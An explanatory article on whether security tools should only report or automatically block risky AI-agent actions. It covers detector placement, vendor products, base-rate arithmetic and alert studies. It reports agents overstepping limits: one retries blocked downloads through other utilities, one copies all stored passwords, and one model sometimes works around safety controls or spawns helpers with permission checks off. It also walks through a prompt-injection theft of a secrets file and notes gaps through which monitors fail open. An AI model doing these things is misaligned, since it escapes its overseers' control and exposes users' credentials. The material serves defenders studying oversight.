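# Report-only alerting and automatic blocking in the security oversight of AI agents

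## Agents, detection rules and the people who read the alerts

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a command shell, a web browser or a company's internal systems. Companies monitor their agents with security software that compares the agents' behaviour against a list of dangerous-looking patterns. When behaviour fits a pattern, software in report-only mode records the event or notifies a person and lets the action go ahead, while software in block mode stops the action without waiting for anyone.

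Security teams have to decide which agent behaviour to block automatically and which only to report. A mistaken block disrupts someone's work, but an alert protects nothing unless someone is awake to read it and has the authority to act. If nobody opens it until morning, the intrusion will already be over. The question became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents intruded into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and alerts fired both before and during the intrusion.

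### One task, call by call

When a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails, the program that runs the agent sends the prompt to the language model. The model cannot act on the developer's machine directly, so it replies with a tool call, which is a request to run one command or use one service, in this case to run the test suite. The program checks whether its settings allow the command, asks the developer for approval if they do not, and then runs it. The output goes back to the model, which makes its next call, such as to open a file, install a missing package, change a line or run the tests again. Even a short task takes several rounds.

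Each step can leave a record. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the guide to exporting data from the coding agent Claude Code, lists separate events for the user's prompt, each request to the model, the decision to accept or reject a tool call, and the tool's result. The decision event shows whether the decision came from a setting, a script or the user. A rejected call produces a decision event but no result event. A shared identifier links these events to the prompt that started them, so an analyst can reconstruct the task afterwards.

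Many companies will have less than this full version. Claude Code sends these events to a company's own systems only if the company switches the export on. By default, the exported events include the length of the prompt but not its text, and they omit the arguments of tool calls. An analyst working from the defaults could see that the agent ran a shell command at 10:14, but not which command it ran.

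The developer's computer produces a second set of records. An endpoint detection and response (EDR) product runs on a laptop or server and logs the programs that start, the files that change and the network connections that programs attempt, regardless of who or what caused them. Many EDR products can also stop a program. In describing how it supervises its own coding agent, Codex, OpenAI (2026) observed that these records mostly show what happened. The agent's logs help explain why, because they contain the original request and the approvals.

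Both sets can flow into a central log system, known as a security information and event management (SIEM) system. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007) explains that SIEM software imports logs from many sources and correlates the events in them. Anthropic leaves detection to this layer. Claude Code emits the raw events, and the company using it has to supply the rules and the alerts.

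How much EDR products miss is disputed. Without the prompt, nobody can tell from a list of processes whether an agent has drifted from what its user asked for. Chris Corde, chief product officer of SentinelOne, a security vendor that sells a product for this gap, makes a broader claim in *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'* (Alspach, 2026). He says conventional EDR cannot see agents' behaviour because it takes place inside the agent platforms. That claim is too strong, because other vendors' endpoint products have caught a good deal of what agents do.

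### From a match to a response

A detection rule is a test that software applies to recorded or attempted behaviour. For example, a rule might look for any program other than the browser that decrypts the browser's saved passwords. Behaviour that satisfies the test produces a match. The system may simply store the match or send it to people as an alert.

Alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates them and responds. Scarfone and Mell (2007) noted in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that an alert message typically contains only basic information and that the reader has to open the system for the rest. Someone therefore has to do triage, a first examination to decide whether the alert needs action and how urgently.

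Every alert also has a severity, which is the urgency assigned by the rule's author or the system. Severity usually determines where the alert goes. Low-severity alerts may join a queue that analysts work through during the day, while high-severity alerts may trigger a page, an urgent notification that interrupts an on-call responder at any hour. If the responder concludes that the danger is real, the next step is containment, which means ending the agent's session, revoking its credentials or isolating the machine. Containment is broader than a block, which stops one action and may leave the agent free to attempt another. Response time is the time from the first suspicious action until a person or system stops the activity.

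At OpenAI, when the endpoint product raises an alert about Codex, an AI triage agent reads the Codex logs for the original request, the approvals and the tool results. It passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the activity was expected, a harmless mistake or something that needs escalation.

Detection rules make two kinds of error. A false positive is a match on harmless behaviour, and a false negative is a failure to match harmful behaviour. Scarfone and Mell wrote that no system eliminates either and that reducing one usually increases the other. They added that many organisations choose to accept more false positives in order to miss less, which takes more of their analysts' time. This approach relies on an analyst reviewing each match before it has any consequence. In block mode no analyst does, so a false positive becomes a false block, meaning that the system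 stops a legitimate action.

### Three jobs under one name

People use "human in the loop" to describe someone who must approve an action before it runs, someone who watches and can intervene, and someone who reads the logs the next day. These roles differ in what happens if the person does nothing. An action that needs approval waits, while one that is only being watched goes ahead, though the watcher may still cut it short or prevent the next one. By the time a reviewer reads the logs, the action has already happened.

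*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes human overseers by their causal role. An approver is a "gate", because the process produces no output without that person's contribution. A watcher is a "switch", because the process runs by default and the person can redirect it. Baum and Laux point out that an influential older scale of automation levels treats the change from one role to the other as just another increment. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. They reserve "human in the loop" for the gate. Everyone else is "on the loop", including people who follow events live, people who review logs daily or weekly, and people who set the limits before the system runs. In a security team, whoever writes the rules is in that last group.

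Common usage is much looser, and official definitions have not made it more precise. In its 2019 guidelines, as summarised by the law firm Kramer Levin, the European Commission's expert group on AI defined human-in-the-loop as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". A watcher has that capability too. Baum and Laux noted that in computer science the phrase covers both a person who repeatedly labels data at a learning system's request and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. A company can therefore truthfully say, under at least one of these definitions, that it keeps a human in the loop even if nobody approves anything.

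Someone who reads report-only alerts cannot be an approver, because the action does not wait for the alert. They can be a watcher or a reviewer, depending on when they read the alert and what counts as the action. Baum and Laux distinguish the two by whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect, however little time has passed. Suppose an agent uploads a confidential file and an analyst opens the alert ten seconds later. The analyst is a reviewer of the upload but a watcher for the rest of the session, since the agent has not yet made its next twenty calls. By the following morning the session is over, and the analyst can only review it.

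Developers and SOC analysts often oversee the same agent in different ways. OpenAI's documentation for Codex describes an approval policy that sets when the agent must ask the developer first, for example before it uses the network or leaves its sandbox, the restricted area in which it normally works. Developers tend to stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. According to an Anthropic study of Claude Code, reported in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, new users approved individual actions and interrupted the agent in roughly 5% of turns. Experienced users let it run but watched it actively, interrupting in roughly 9% of turns. An analyst who depends on alerts cannot watch the session this way and learns of it only when a rule matches.

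### Detection and prevention before agents

Security teams argued over reporting and blocking long before they had AI agents to supervise. NIST's 2001 guide was called *Intrusion Detection Systems*, and Scarfone and Mell added prevention to the title of the 2007 guide that replaced it. They define an intrusion detection system as software that automates the monitoring of a computer system or network for signs of possible incidents. An intrusion prevention system does the same and can also try to stop the incidents. Administrators can usually turn off its prevention features, which makes it work as a detection system, so Scarfone and Mell use a single abbreviation for both.

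TaoSecurity's blog post *Comment on Draft NIST Publications* (2006) had already objected that the draft seemed to treat detection and prevention as equivalent functions. It argued that vendors had sold prevention products as a cure for false positives, even though those products were supposed to rely on the same inspection logic as detection products. If so, a rule will be wrong just as often when it blocks as when it reports, and only the consequences will differ.

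In their advice for NIST, Scarfone and Mell told organisations to start a new deployment with a few sensors and with prevention disabled, because an untuned system is likely to produce many false positives. They also described a simulation mode, in which the product takes no preventive action but indicates when it would have. In this account, report-only mode is partly preparation for blocking, because administrators can correct the settings before the product starts to stop real traffic.

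NIST issued a draft revision in 2012 but never finished it. It later retired the draft, saying the comments it had received no longer applied to the relevant technologies or threat models. The 2007 text is still the final version, and in it "agent" means a monitoring program on a computer.

### What agents change

An AI agent often works under its user's account. Claude Code has no separate service account, so its events attribute every command and file edit to the developer who started the session. A rule that looks for unfamiliar logins has little to match, because the login is genuine and the user is authorized.

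Agents also do ordinary work in ways that resemble an attack. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined a week of June 2026 data from the security company's Windows endpoint product, which runs some rules in block mode and others silently. Rules about access to stored credentials accounted for 56.2% of the blocking-rule hits set off by coding agents, measured by number of machines, and rules about running suspicious code accounted for another 28.8%. The most frequent credential rule fires when a program decrypts data saved by the browser. In the example Sophos traced, a browser automation add-on had decrypted the data, almost certainly for a harmless purpose. The silent rules mostly matched behaviour that looked like evading detection or contacting an attacker's server.

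These figures are shares of hits, without totals, so they don't show how often agents trip rules. Sophos called the data a first pass and the shift "not large yet". The individual cases are more informative. In one, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official Python site, using a Windows utility that attackers also favour. A rule blocked the attempt, and one second later the agent tried again with a small variation. About ten minutes later it made several more attempts, then switched to a different utility within three seconds. Sophos remarked that this kind of switching used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script.

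No analyst can triage an alert in the second between two such attempts. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report led from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expected machine speed to shrink the time available for detection and response, perhaps until defences that rely on human analysis stop working. Their forecast was about attackers' agents, but a company's own agent that goes wrong can act just as fast. They also warned that hostile agents may blend in with the legitimate ones on a network. A security team that silences its rules for every known coding agent would make such an intruder harder to detect.

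Sometimes even a careful investigation is inconclusive. Elastic, another security vendor, examined a developer's laptop on which, in July 2026, a Claude Code session had sent login details to a temporary web address, exposed a local service to the internet and arranged for the connection to survive a restart. The records fitted a developer administering a private dashboard with an agent's help, but they also fitted something more serious. Some sessions in that period ran with a setting that bypasses permission prompts, so there were fewer approvals to check. Elastic did not choose between the two explanations, and advised analysts to record both and to keep such alerts at high severity even when the parent program is a trusted coding agent.

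## Where a detector sits and what it can do to an action

Elastic's analysts were studying commands that had already run, so their conclusions could not have changed the outcome. To stop an action, a detector has to check it before it runs, and the program that runs the agent has to wait for the result. A detector that works this way is called inline. An out-of-band detector reads logs or other telemetry after the action has run, so it can report the action or trigger containment but cannot stop it.

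A detector's position therefore limits which modes it can use. Administrators can set an inline detector to report without blocking and switch it to blocking later, but no setting lets an out-of-band detector block an action.

Microsoft offers both positions in Agent 365, its system for managing a company's agents. The April 2026 release note in devicebase's *(Preview) Microsoft Defender now integrates with Microsoft Agent 365* (2026) describes two ways to connect an agent to Defender, Microsoft's security product. If developers build Microsoft's software kit into the agent, the SOC gets alerts and searchable records in near real time. If the agent's tool calls go through Microsoft's gateway, Defender can evaluate each call and block it before it runs.

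The terms don't reliably show whether a detector only sends alerts or can also block an action. In the release note, "near-real-time" describes the alerts, but Microsoft (2026) elsewhere used "near real-time protection" for the gateway's blocking. A buyer learns more by asking whether the tool call is held until the detector returns a decision.

### Microsoft Defender's inspection points and modes

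Some coding agents have hooks, which are fixed points where outside software can inspect what the agent is doing and intervene. Microsoft Defender uses these hooks for runtime protection, which covers agents on employees' computers. It scans for prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content the agent will read, such as a web page or a file. Microsoft explains that agents cannot reliably tell such instructions from the legitimate content around them, and that a local agent that follows them does so with its user's privileges.

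Defender scans the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each tool's response afterwards. It can stop an action if it finds a match in the prompt or the pending call. If the match is in the response, the tool has already run and no detector can undo what it did, but Defender can still prevent whatever the agent would have done next because of the response.

What follows a match depends on the mode:

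- **Block:** Defender stops the threat and, subject to the device's notification rules, tells the user both in the agent's own interface and through a Windows notification. It records the detection on the device and sends a security alert, which it groups with related alerts into an incident for the SOC.
- **Audit:** Defender records the detection and lets the action continue. It still raises a security alert.
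- **Disabled:** Defender does not inspect the agent's activity at all, so this feature neither blocks nor reports anything.

Microsoft advises customers to begin with Defender in audit mode. In this mode, Defender still checks each call inline, while it could be stopped, but then lets it proceed. The customer therefore accepts the small delay of an inline check but gets only about as much protection as a log would provide.

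Microsoft announced on 17 November 2026 that runtime protection on Windows had moved from preview to general availability (*Ignite 2026*, 2026). Microsoft's *defender news* names Claude Code, GitHub Copilot CLI, OpenClaw and ChatGPT Desktop among the supported agents. At launch, runtime protection covered only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, although Defender could already discover more than 20 kinds of local agent. Discovery adds an agent to an inventory. If Defender can identify an agent but not inspect it, the agent gets no runtime protection in any mode.

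The device must also report to Defender for Endpoint and run Defender Antivirus in active mode, according to *Securing AI Agents With Runtime Protection Using Microsoft Defender And Intune* (Nair, 2026). A company that relies on another vendor's antivirus may therefore own the feature but be unable to use it.

### A secrets file, in block mode and in audit mode

Microsoft illustrates the feature with an attempted data theft. A developer asks a coding agent a question about a project, and the agent fetches the project's documentation. The documentation contains hidden instructions to read the local .env file, where developers often keep passwords and access keys, and post its contents to an outside address.

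Defender first checks the fetch request and flags nothing, since reading documentation is harmless. The tool runs and returns the page. Defender then scans the page and finds the hidden instruction before the agent acts on it.

Block mode stops the agent at this point, so the file's contents stay on the laptop. The developer sees a notice inside the agent and another from Windows. The SOC receives an alert titled "Suspicious AI prompt injection", with the chain of processes that led to it, and investigates the failed attempt.

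In audit mode, the same scan produces the same match and an alert, but the agent continues with the hidden instruction in its context. The data may still not leave, because the model might ignore the instruction or the agent's settings might make it ask the developer before contacting an outside address. Otherwise, the agent makes one tool call to read the file and another to send it, and Defender allows both calls even if they also produce matches.

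Microsoft describes notifications to the user only for block mode, so the developer may not notice the two extra calls, which would appear only in the agent's display among all the others. An analyst who opens the alert a minute later is probably too late to stop the file from being sent. The SOC then has to find out what the agent sent, revoke the passwords and keys in it, and check whether anyone has already used them.

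With runtime protection disabled, the data leaves under the same conditions as in audit mode, but this feature raises no alert. An endpoint rule about programs that open credential files might still raise one.

If Defender missed the hidden text on the page, it could still detect the attack when it scans the call that reads the file or the call that sends it. Detection is probably less likely at those points. Coding agents routinely open configuration files, and a request to read one may show no trace of the web page that prompted it.

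A more basic limit is that the scan looks only for planted instructions, so it misses harm an agent does without them, for instance by taking a forbidden shortcut to finish its task.

### Reading the same theft from the logs

Google's service for agents on its own cloud uses telemetry and logs. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a watcher process that collects information about the programs, scripts and libraries an agent runs. The service analyses these events, partly by using language-processing models to check scripts for malicious code. When it detects an incident, it sends a finding to the customer's security console in near real time. Its runtime detectors are in preview.

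Suppose the agent in Microsoft's example ran there instead of on a laptop. One of Google's detectors produces a finding after the agent runs a command that searches for private keys or passwords, but the service does not delay the agent's next command, which sends the file. The watcher can also take up to a minute to start, so an agent that fetched the page, read the file and sent it within that minute might finish before monitoring began.

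When the service does not identify an incident, it stores none of the information it collected, so an investigator who learns of the theft a week later would have to rely on other logs.

Google also runs detectors on its audit logs, and several of these detect a theft only after it is complete. One reports that an agent has saved company data outside the organisation, which Google rates as high severity by default. Google gives a low rating to an agent scanning for open network ports, a common early step in an attack. Both findings arrive after the event, but after a port scan there may still be something left to protect.

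Out-of-band detection has advantages that this example doesn't show. A hook passes along the tool call as the agent wrote it, such as a request to run the project's tests. If one of the test scripts opens the secrets file, the request doesn't show that, but an out-of-band monitor that records running programs might catch it. Out-of-band software can also run slower analyses and compare events across many machines, since no agent is waiting for the result.

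Elastic's endpoint software can prevent some behaviour on the machines where it runs, and its SIEM detects other behaviour from logs. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Elastic published a guide to the rules that would match similar behaviour, listing detection and prevention rules separately. All 22 rules for cloud accounts and Kubernetes (software that runs programs across a cluster of machines) are detection rules. Most of them depend on audit logs, which record requests that the platform has already handled. The prevention rules mainly cover programs and connections on a single machine.

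The secrets-file theft could trigger rules on both lists. Elastic has a detection rule for AI tools that open sensitive files and a prevention rule for uploads to file-hosting services. An agent could set off an alert by reading the file, and the prevention rule could then block its attempt to send the contents if the outside address belonged to a service the rule covers.

Agents often repeat an action that has already succeeded, or follow a skilled move with a malformed command. Elastic treats these habits as context for analysts who are correlating alerts, and recommends against using them as stand-alone block rules. The habits help show that an agent is at work, but in most companies that is not a reason to stop it.

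### Stopping the agent after the action

An out-of-band detector can do more than notify people if the company connects it to a system that can act. In Microsoft's example, an attacker tricks a developer into handing over access to a GitHub account, then misuses GitHub Copilot CLI through that account. Defender can detect the suspicious activity, disable the account and revoke its sessions without waiting for an analyst.

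Automatic containment can be very fast by human standards. Microsoft says its system for disrupting attacks stops ransomware in an average of 30 seconds. That may save most of a company's files, because encrypting them takes time. It does much less to protect a single small file, which an agent can read and send in a few seconds.

Microsoft moved further towards controlling the agent itself in October 2026, when Hayete Gallot, who heads Microsoft Security, argued that companies should treat agents as insiders. According to Cornelißen (2026, *Microsoft*), the argument is that the models are not malicious, but their training rewards them for reaching goals, they do not know the company's rules, and they often have more access than they need. Treating agents as insiders covers misbehaviour that no planted instruction caused, which a scan for prompt injection is poorly suited to catch.

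Microsoft's announcement, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), presented new capabilities to contain agent risk and adapt protection continuously. These included Guardian Agents, which joined Project Perception, Microsoft's family of AI agents for security work. According to Radar Digital's *Microsoft announces Guardian Agents to monitor AI agents* (2026), Guardian Agents continuously assess the risk of a company's agents, and the new controls can reduce an agent's permissions, block operations or require human approval. Defender's discovery feature also grew to cover 60 types of local agent.

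Cornelißen noted that the parts of the announcement were at very different stages of readiness. A month later, Microsoft (2026) moved "dynamic agent risk", a continuously updated view of each agent's risk, only as far as preview. The same post described controls that restrict a risky agent while preserving the employee's access. These would solve a problem with local agents. When an agent works under its user's account, the obvious way to contain it is to suspend the account, which also locks out the employee.

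A risk assessment can lead a company to remove an agent's access to secrets before the agent reads a malicious page, or after a first theft and before a second. But if the agent still has access when it reads the page, only an inline control, such as a check on the tool call, can stop the upload.

### Flagging, masking, asking and blocking

Products also offer actions between reporting and blocking. MintMCP's *Agent Monitor rules*, the documentation for a product that monitors coding agents, describes the usual range. A rule can flag an action, which logs it and lets it run. It can mask the matching content, so the agent continues with a redacted version. It can pause a tool call and ask the user to approve it, or it can block the call and return an error to the agent. It can also send an alert to a Slack channel.

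If the detector only flags the upload of the secrets file, the event is logged but the file is still stolen. Masking the passwords when the reading tool returns the file's contents would let the agent keep working, and an upload of what it had read would contain nothing useful. Masking would not help if the agent sent the file directly with a single command, because the contents would never pass through the model. Asking the user works if the user reads the question and recognises the danger. Blocking the upload keeps the data in whether or not anyone is watching.

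These descriptions hold only where the agent's hooks support them, and often the hooks don't. For example, MintMCP's "ask user" rule pauses the call if the agent's hooks can prompt the user. If they can't, MintMCP blocks the call on most agents, but on OpenAI's Codex the call proceeds and the agent receives the rule's reason as advice. A single company-wide rule may therefore affect developers differently, depending on which agent they use.

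Codex is the worrying case because the advice goes to the same agent that has just accepted a hidden instruction from a web page. MintMCP records the event, so in practice the rule is report-only, with advice to the agent added.

Blocking and masking vary in the same way:

| Agent | A block rule on the user's prompt | A mask rule on a tool's output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Stops the prompt | The model receives the redacted output |
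| Codex | Stops the prompt | The model does not receive the output at all |
| Cursor, newer hooks | Stops the prompt | The model receives the redacted output |
| Cursor, older hooks | Stops the prompt | No effect |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | No effect, because the model already has the prompt | Redacted if the tool succeeded; if it failed, the model sees the original error |

When a tool fails on GitHub Copilot CLI, MintMCP redacts the secret in its own stored copy of the error, but the model has already received the original. An investigator who looks only at the stored copy might wrongly conclude that the secret never reached the model.

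No agent in the table lets a detector block an action after the tool has run, because the action has already happened. Defender's response scan is limited for the same reason. Withholding the tool's output protects the model from a hidden instruction or keeps a password out of the conversation, but it does not restore a deleted file or undo an upload.

An action that a detector marks "deny" may still go ahead. Datadog, a monitoring company, sells AI Guard, which evaluates the requests agents make. Datadog's *Triage and Investigate AI Guard Signals* describes one field for the evaluation, ALLOW or DENY, and another for whether the product blocked anything. Each service has a blocking policy that determines whether AI Guard stops an unsafe request or only tags it. Datadog therefore gives customers separate queries for denied evaluations and blocked traffic. A count of denials does not show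 how many requests the product stopped.

### When the detector does not answer

An inline detector can crash, lose its network connection or take too long, which leaves the agent's program with a tool call waiting and no verdict. A fail-open system then lets the call run, while a fail-closed system stops it.

If the system fails closed, a broken detector can halt every agent that depends on it, including agents doing urgent work. If it fails open, agents keep working without protection, perhaps without anyone noticing, and an attacker can get past the detector by disabling it. A company could reasonably fail open for reading documentation and fail closed for sending files outside the company, because the consequences of a mistake are so different.

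The same choice arises when the detector works but the agent cannot carry out the rule. MintMCP says its mask rule for tool output fails closed on Codex. Codex's hooks cannot rewrite the output, so the product withholds all of it. The "ask user" rule, by contrast, in effect fails open on Codex. The choice also arises when a system asks for human approval and no human replies.

Out-of-band detection always fails open, because the action does not wait for it. If Google's watcher has not started, the agent works unwatched. Microsoft's overview of Defender's runtime protection does not specify what happens to a tool call if a scan fails. It does state that tamper protection prevents unauthorised changes to the setting, which makes it harder for an agent or an intruder to turn off block mode.

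Inline checks also take time when they work. Microsoft calls the added delay "minimal" because Defender runs a quick scan at each check instead of monitoring the agent continuously, but it gives no figure. If a task has one prompt and 40 tool calls, and the detector checks the prompt once and each call twice, the agent waits 81 times. At 50 milliseconds a check, this adds about four seconds, which few developers would notice. At one second a check, which is plausible if the detector consults a large language model, it adds 81 seconds.

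The delay limits what an inline detector can examine. A quick scan of one web page can find a hidden instruction. Working out whether twenty harmless-looking calls add up to a theft takes longer and needs more context, and for most of those calls the developer would wait without any benefit. A company can run the quick check inline and leave the slower analysis to software that reads the logs, but that analysis will often finish after the agent does.

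## When blocking costs more than it saves

An inline detector adds a few seconds of delay, but it disrupts work more when it stops an agent that was doing nothing wrong. A developer then has to work out what happened, get someone to allow the command and restart the task. If this happens every day, developers may look for ways around the detector.

The case for report-only rules rests on how rare harmful actions are. Agents make huge numbers of tool calls, nearly all of them harmless, so even an accurate rule will mostly match harmless ones. A company that blocks every match will mostly block its own developers' harmless work. In report-only mode, these false positives take up some of an analyst's time but don't stop anyone's work.

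### Why most matches are harmless

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied a familiar result about medical tests to security alarms. Suppose a test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. In a population of a million, 100 people are sick and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 9,999 also test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

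Axelsson imagined a small computer site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two attacks a day. Each attack affects about ten records, so Axelsson treated the million records as 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. If the detector catches both intrusions and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless events, the site gets about one false alarm a day, and two in three alarms are real. If the false-alarm rate is one in 1,000, the detector still classifies 99.9% of harmless events correctly, but the site gets about 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms are real.

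Catching more intrusions only slightly raises the share of alarms that are real. At the lower false-alarm rate, 66% of alarms are real if the detector catches every intrusion, and 58% are real if it catches only 70% of them. The false-alarm rate is what limits this share, and in the published results Axelsson reviewed, several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high.

Harmful behaviour by companies' own agents also seems to be rare. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories, or records of an agent's work, from its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, which is at most about one alert per 10,000 trajectories. Many of these alerts came from staff testing the agents, and no real conversation reached the highest severity. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 worked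 around safety controls, or launched helper agents with permission checks off, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. Both companies could count only what their monitors detected, so the true rates may be higher.

When successful attacks are rare, a guard's test results can be misleading. *SkillHarm* (2026) tested two language models as guards on a balanced sample of 200 agent runs. For one type of attack, GPT-5.6 Terra missed only 4% of the successful attacks, but it also blocked 42% of the runs in which no attack succeeded. If half the sample consisted of successful attacks, about 70% of its blocks were correct. If attacks succeed in one run in 10,000, only about 0.02% of the same guard's blocks would be correct.

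The other guard, Sonnet 5, blocked 14% to 26% of the runs without a successful attack, depending on the type of attack. It missed 36% to 44% of the successful attacks. If there were one attack in every 10,000 runs, at best about 0.04% of its blocks would be correct.

### Intezer's 73,000 alerts

Security teams have lacked figures on how their existing rules behave once staff start using agents. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) provides some, based on data from customers of the security company Intezer. Intezer's researchers reviewed about 16.9 million SOC alerts and found that about 73,000, or 0.43%, related to AI tools and agents. The monthly number of these alerts grew by 685% between February and June 2026.

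The researchers sorted the 73,000 alerts by the activity behind them:

- **Noise (94.1%, or roughly 68,700 alerts):** legitimate activity that matched a rule, usually one that someone wrote before AI agents existed.
- **Risk (5.8%, or roughly 4,200 alerts):** a genuine exposure without a compromise, such as an agent running with its permission prompts switched off.
- **Real attacks (0.02%, or roughly 15 alerts):** a confirmed compromise or an attacker's operation.

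The confirmed attacks were all phishing emails that used the names of well-known AI products as bait, and none came from a company's own agent. Rules that watch what agents do therefore caught no confirmed attacks in the sample, and even 0.02% is too high an estimate of their rate.

Many of the false alarms came from software that any company might install. The genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop app set off a rule called "Ransomware Operations detected" at several customers. At another customer, a coding agent used a Windows utility to set up a shell environment, and a single rule about that utility produced 55% of the alerts in the study that received a "critical" verdict. In block mode, that rule would have repeatedly interrupted a developer's routine setup.

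However, the rules differed so much that an average over all of them is a poor guide to whether any one should block. Among the noisiest rules, 77% to 99% of matches were benign, except for the ClickFix rule, where only 37% were. ClickFix is a trick that persuades users to run a malicious command themselves. That rule often fired on agents whose users had turned off permission prompts, which Fishbein counted as a risk.

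Intezer sells automated triage, so it has a commercial interest in showing that SOCs face a growing number of false alerts. Its product automatically closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts and escalated 5.4% to a human analyst. Fishbein does not say how many alerts a person reviewed for the final classification. If the product wrongly closed an attack as benign and nobody checked, the study would probably have counted it as noise.

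The results also depend on what counts as harmful. In one case, an agent that needed a single access token copied every password stored on a Mac into a temporary file. Nobody stole the passwords, so this was not an attack, but many security teams would want to stop it. Confirmed attacks made up 0.02% of the alerts, and the harmful share is nearly 300 times as high if it includes exposures like this one.

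The proportion of alerts that turn out to be attacks also depends on when they are counted. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed 86 cases that the company's managed response service had tagged for AI involvement over a year. Of these, 34 were adversarial activity, 25 were harmless developer tools that had set off behavioural rules, and 27 merely contained an AI keyword. The adversarial share was therefore 40%, compared with Intezer's 0.02%, presumably because analysts and software had discarded most of the harmless alerts before anyone opened a case. A block rule acts on raw matches, so a figure like Intezer's is the relevant one. As at Intezer, most of the attacks involved criminals impersonating AI brands.

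### The point at which blocking pays

A low base rate does not settle the question, because a harmful action can cost far more than a mistaken block. A simple calculation compares the two. It needs four quantities:

- **p** is the chance that a match is harmful.
- **L** is the loss if the harm runs its full course.
- **B** is the cost of a false block.
- **h** is the share of the harm that occurs before a person responds to an alert.

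If the rule only reports, the company loses h × L whenever a match is harmful, so the expected cost per match is p × h × L. If the rule blocks and the block prevents all the harm, only harmless matches cost anything, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × B. Assume that triage costs the same in both modes, so that it drops out of the comparison. Blocking is then cheaper when

p × h × L > (1 − p) × B

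which rearranges to

p > B / (B + h × L)

Suppose, for illustration, that a false block costs $50 of a developer's time, a successful theft costs $50,000, and 90% of the damage is done before anyone responds. The threshold is 50 / (50 + 45,000), or about 0.11%, so blocking pays if more than about one match in 900 is harmful.

At p = 0.02%, Intezer's figure for real attacks, two of every 10,000 matches are harmful. Blocking all 10,000 saves $90,000, but the 9,998 false blocks cost $499,900, so the company loses about $410,000. With a better rule, at p = 0.2%, 20 of every 10,000 matches are harmful. Blocking them all then saves $900,000 and costs $499,000, so the rule should block even though 998 of every 1,000 blocks are mistakes.

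The threshold moves a long way when the other quantities change:

| Cost of a false block (B) | Loss (L) | Share of harm before a response (h) | Blocking pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50,000 | 0.9 | 0.11% |
| $50 | $50,000 | 0.01 | 9.1% |
| $500 | $50,000 | 0.9 | 1.1% |
| $50 | $500 | 0.9 | 10% |
| $50 | $5 million | 0.9 | 0.0011% |

Report-only mode makes most sense when a person can respond before much harm is done. If only 1% of the damage happens before an analyst responds (h = 0.01), blocking adds little, and a rule that is right one time in twenty should still only report. This might be true of an agent slowly using up a cloud budget, but it is rarely true of one sending a secrets file, which takes seconds. The value of h depends mainly on how quickly the alert reaches someone who can act.

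The argument from base rates also fails when the possible loss is very large. With the other illustrative values unchanged, the break-even loss at p = 0.02% is about $278,000. If an agent could destroy a production database at a cost of $5 million, about 18 times that amount, blocking would still be worthwhile. A company could therefore reasonably block attempts to delete backups while only reporting attempts to download an installer, even if both rules were equally noisy.

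Base rates are a problem for alerts as well as blocks. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, and relied instead on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. By that standard, staff would lose faith in alarms at Axelsson's second false-alarm rate, where only 2% are real. But 2% is about 18 times the 0.11% threshold, so a rule can be far too noisy for an analyst to take seriously and still save money by blocking. If analysts start to ignore its alerts, h rises towards 1 and the case for blocking becomes stronger.

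The cost of a false block, B, is unlikely to stay constant as false blocks become more frequent, so multiplying a small B by a very large number of blocks gives an unreliable total. At a site with a couple of dozen users, a hundred false blocks a day is about four per person. The first might cost $50, but by the end of the week developers might have moved their work to machines without the detector.

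The threshold also depends on the other assumptions. If a block prevents only half the harm that reporting would have allowed, perhaps because the agent finds another route, the threshold doubles to about 0.22%, and the rule with p = 0.2% should go back to reporting. If every report costs $20 to triage and blocks need no triage, the threshold falls to about 0.07%.

The calculation also applies to Intezer's risk category. L should be the average loss per exposure, because most exposures probably never lead to a theft. Blocking every match would break even at an average loss of about $900, or roughly one full $50,000 loss in every 55 exposures. If every exposure cost $50,000, p = 5.8% would be more than 50 times the threshold, and a company should block every match. Fishbein gives no figure for how often an exposure leads to a full loss, so a team that blocks because of the 5.8% or dismisses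 it as harmless is assuming a rate.

Some policies do not fix the response to each match in advance. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations-research paper that predates AI agents, notes that acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond. Waiting for more evidence makes sense when an intruder stays for days, but an agent may finish its task before a second signal arrives.

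### The January 2023 shortcut deletions

A false block can do much more harm than interrupting a command. On 13 January 2023, a Microsoft security product began deleting application shortcuts from customers' Windows computers. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) is Microsoft's account of the fault.

Attack surface reduction (ASR) rules restrict behaviour that malware often relies on. The rule in this case was meant to stop macros, which are small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions. After a faulty update to its detection logic, it also matched ordinary files, mostly shortcuts, and deleted them. Users could no longer open programs from the Start menu or taskbar in the usual way.

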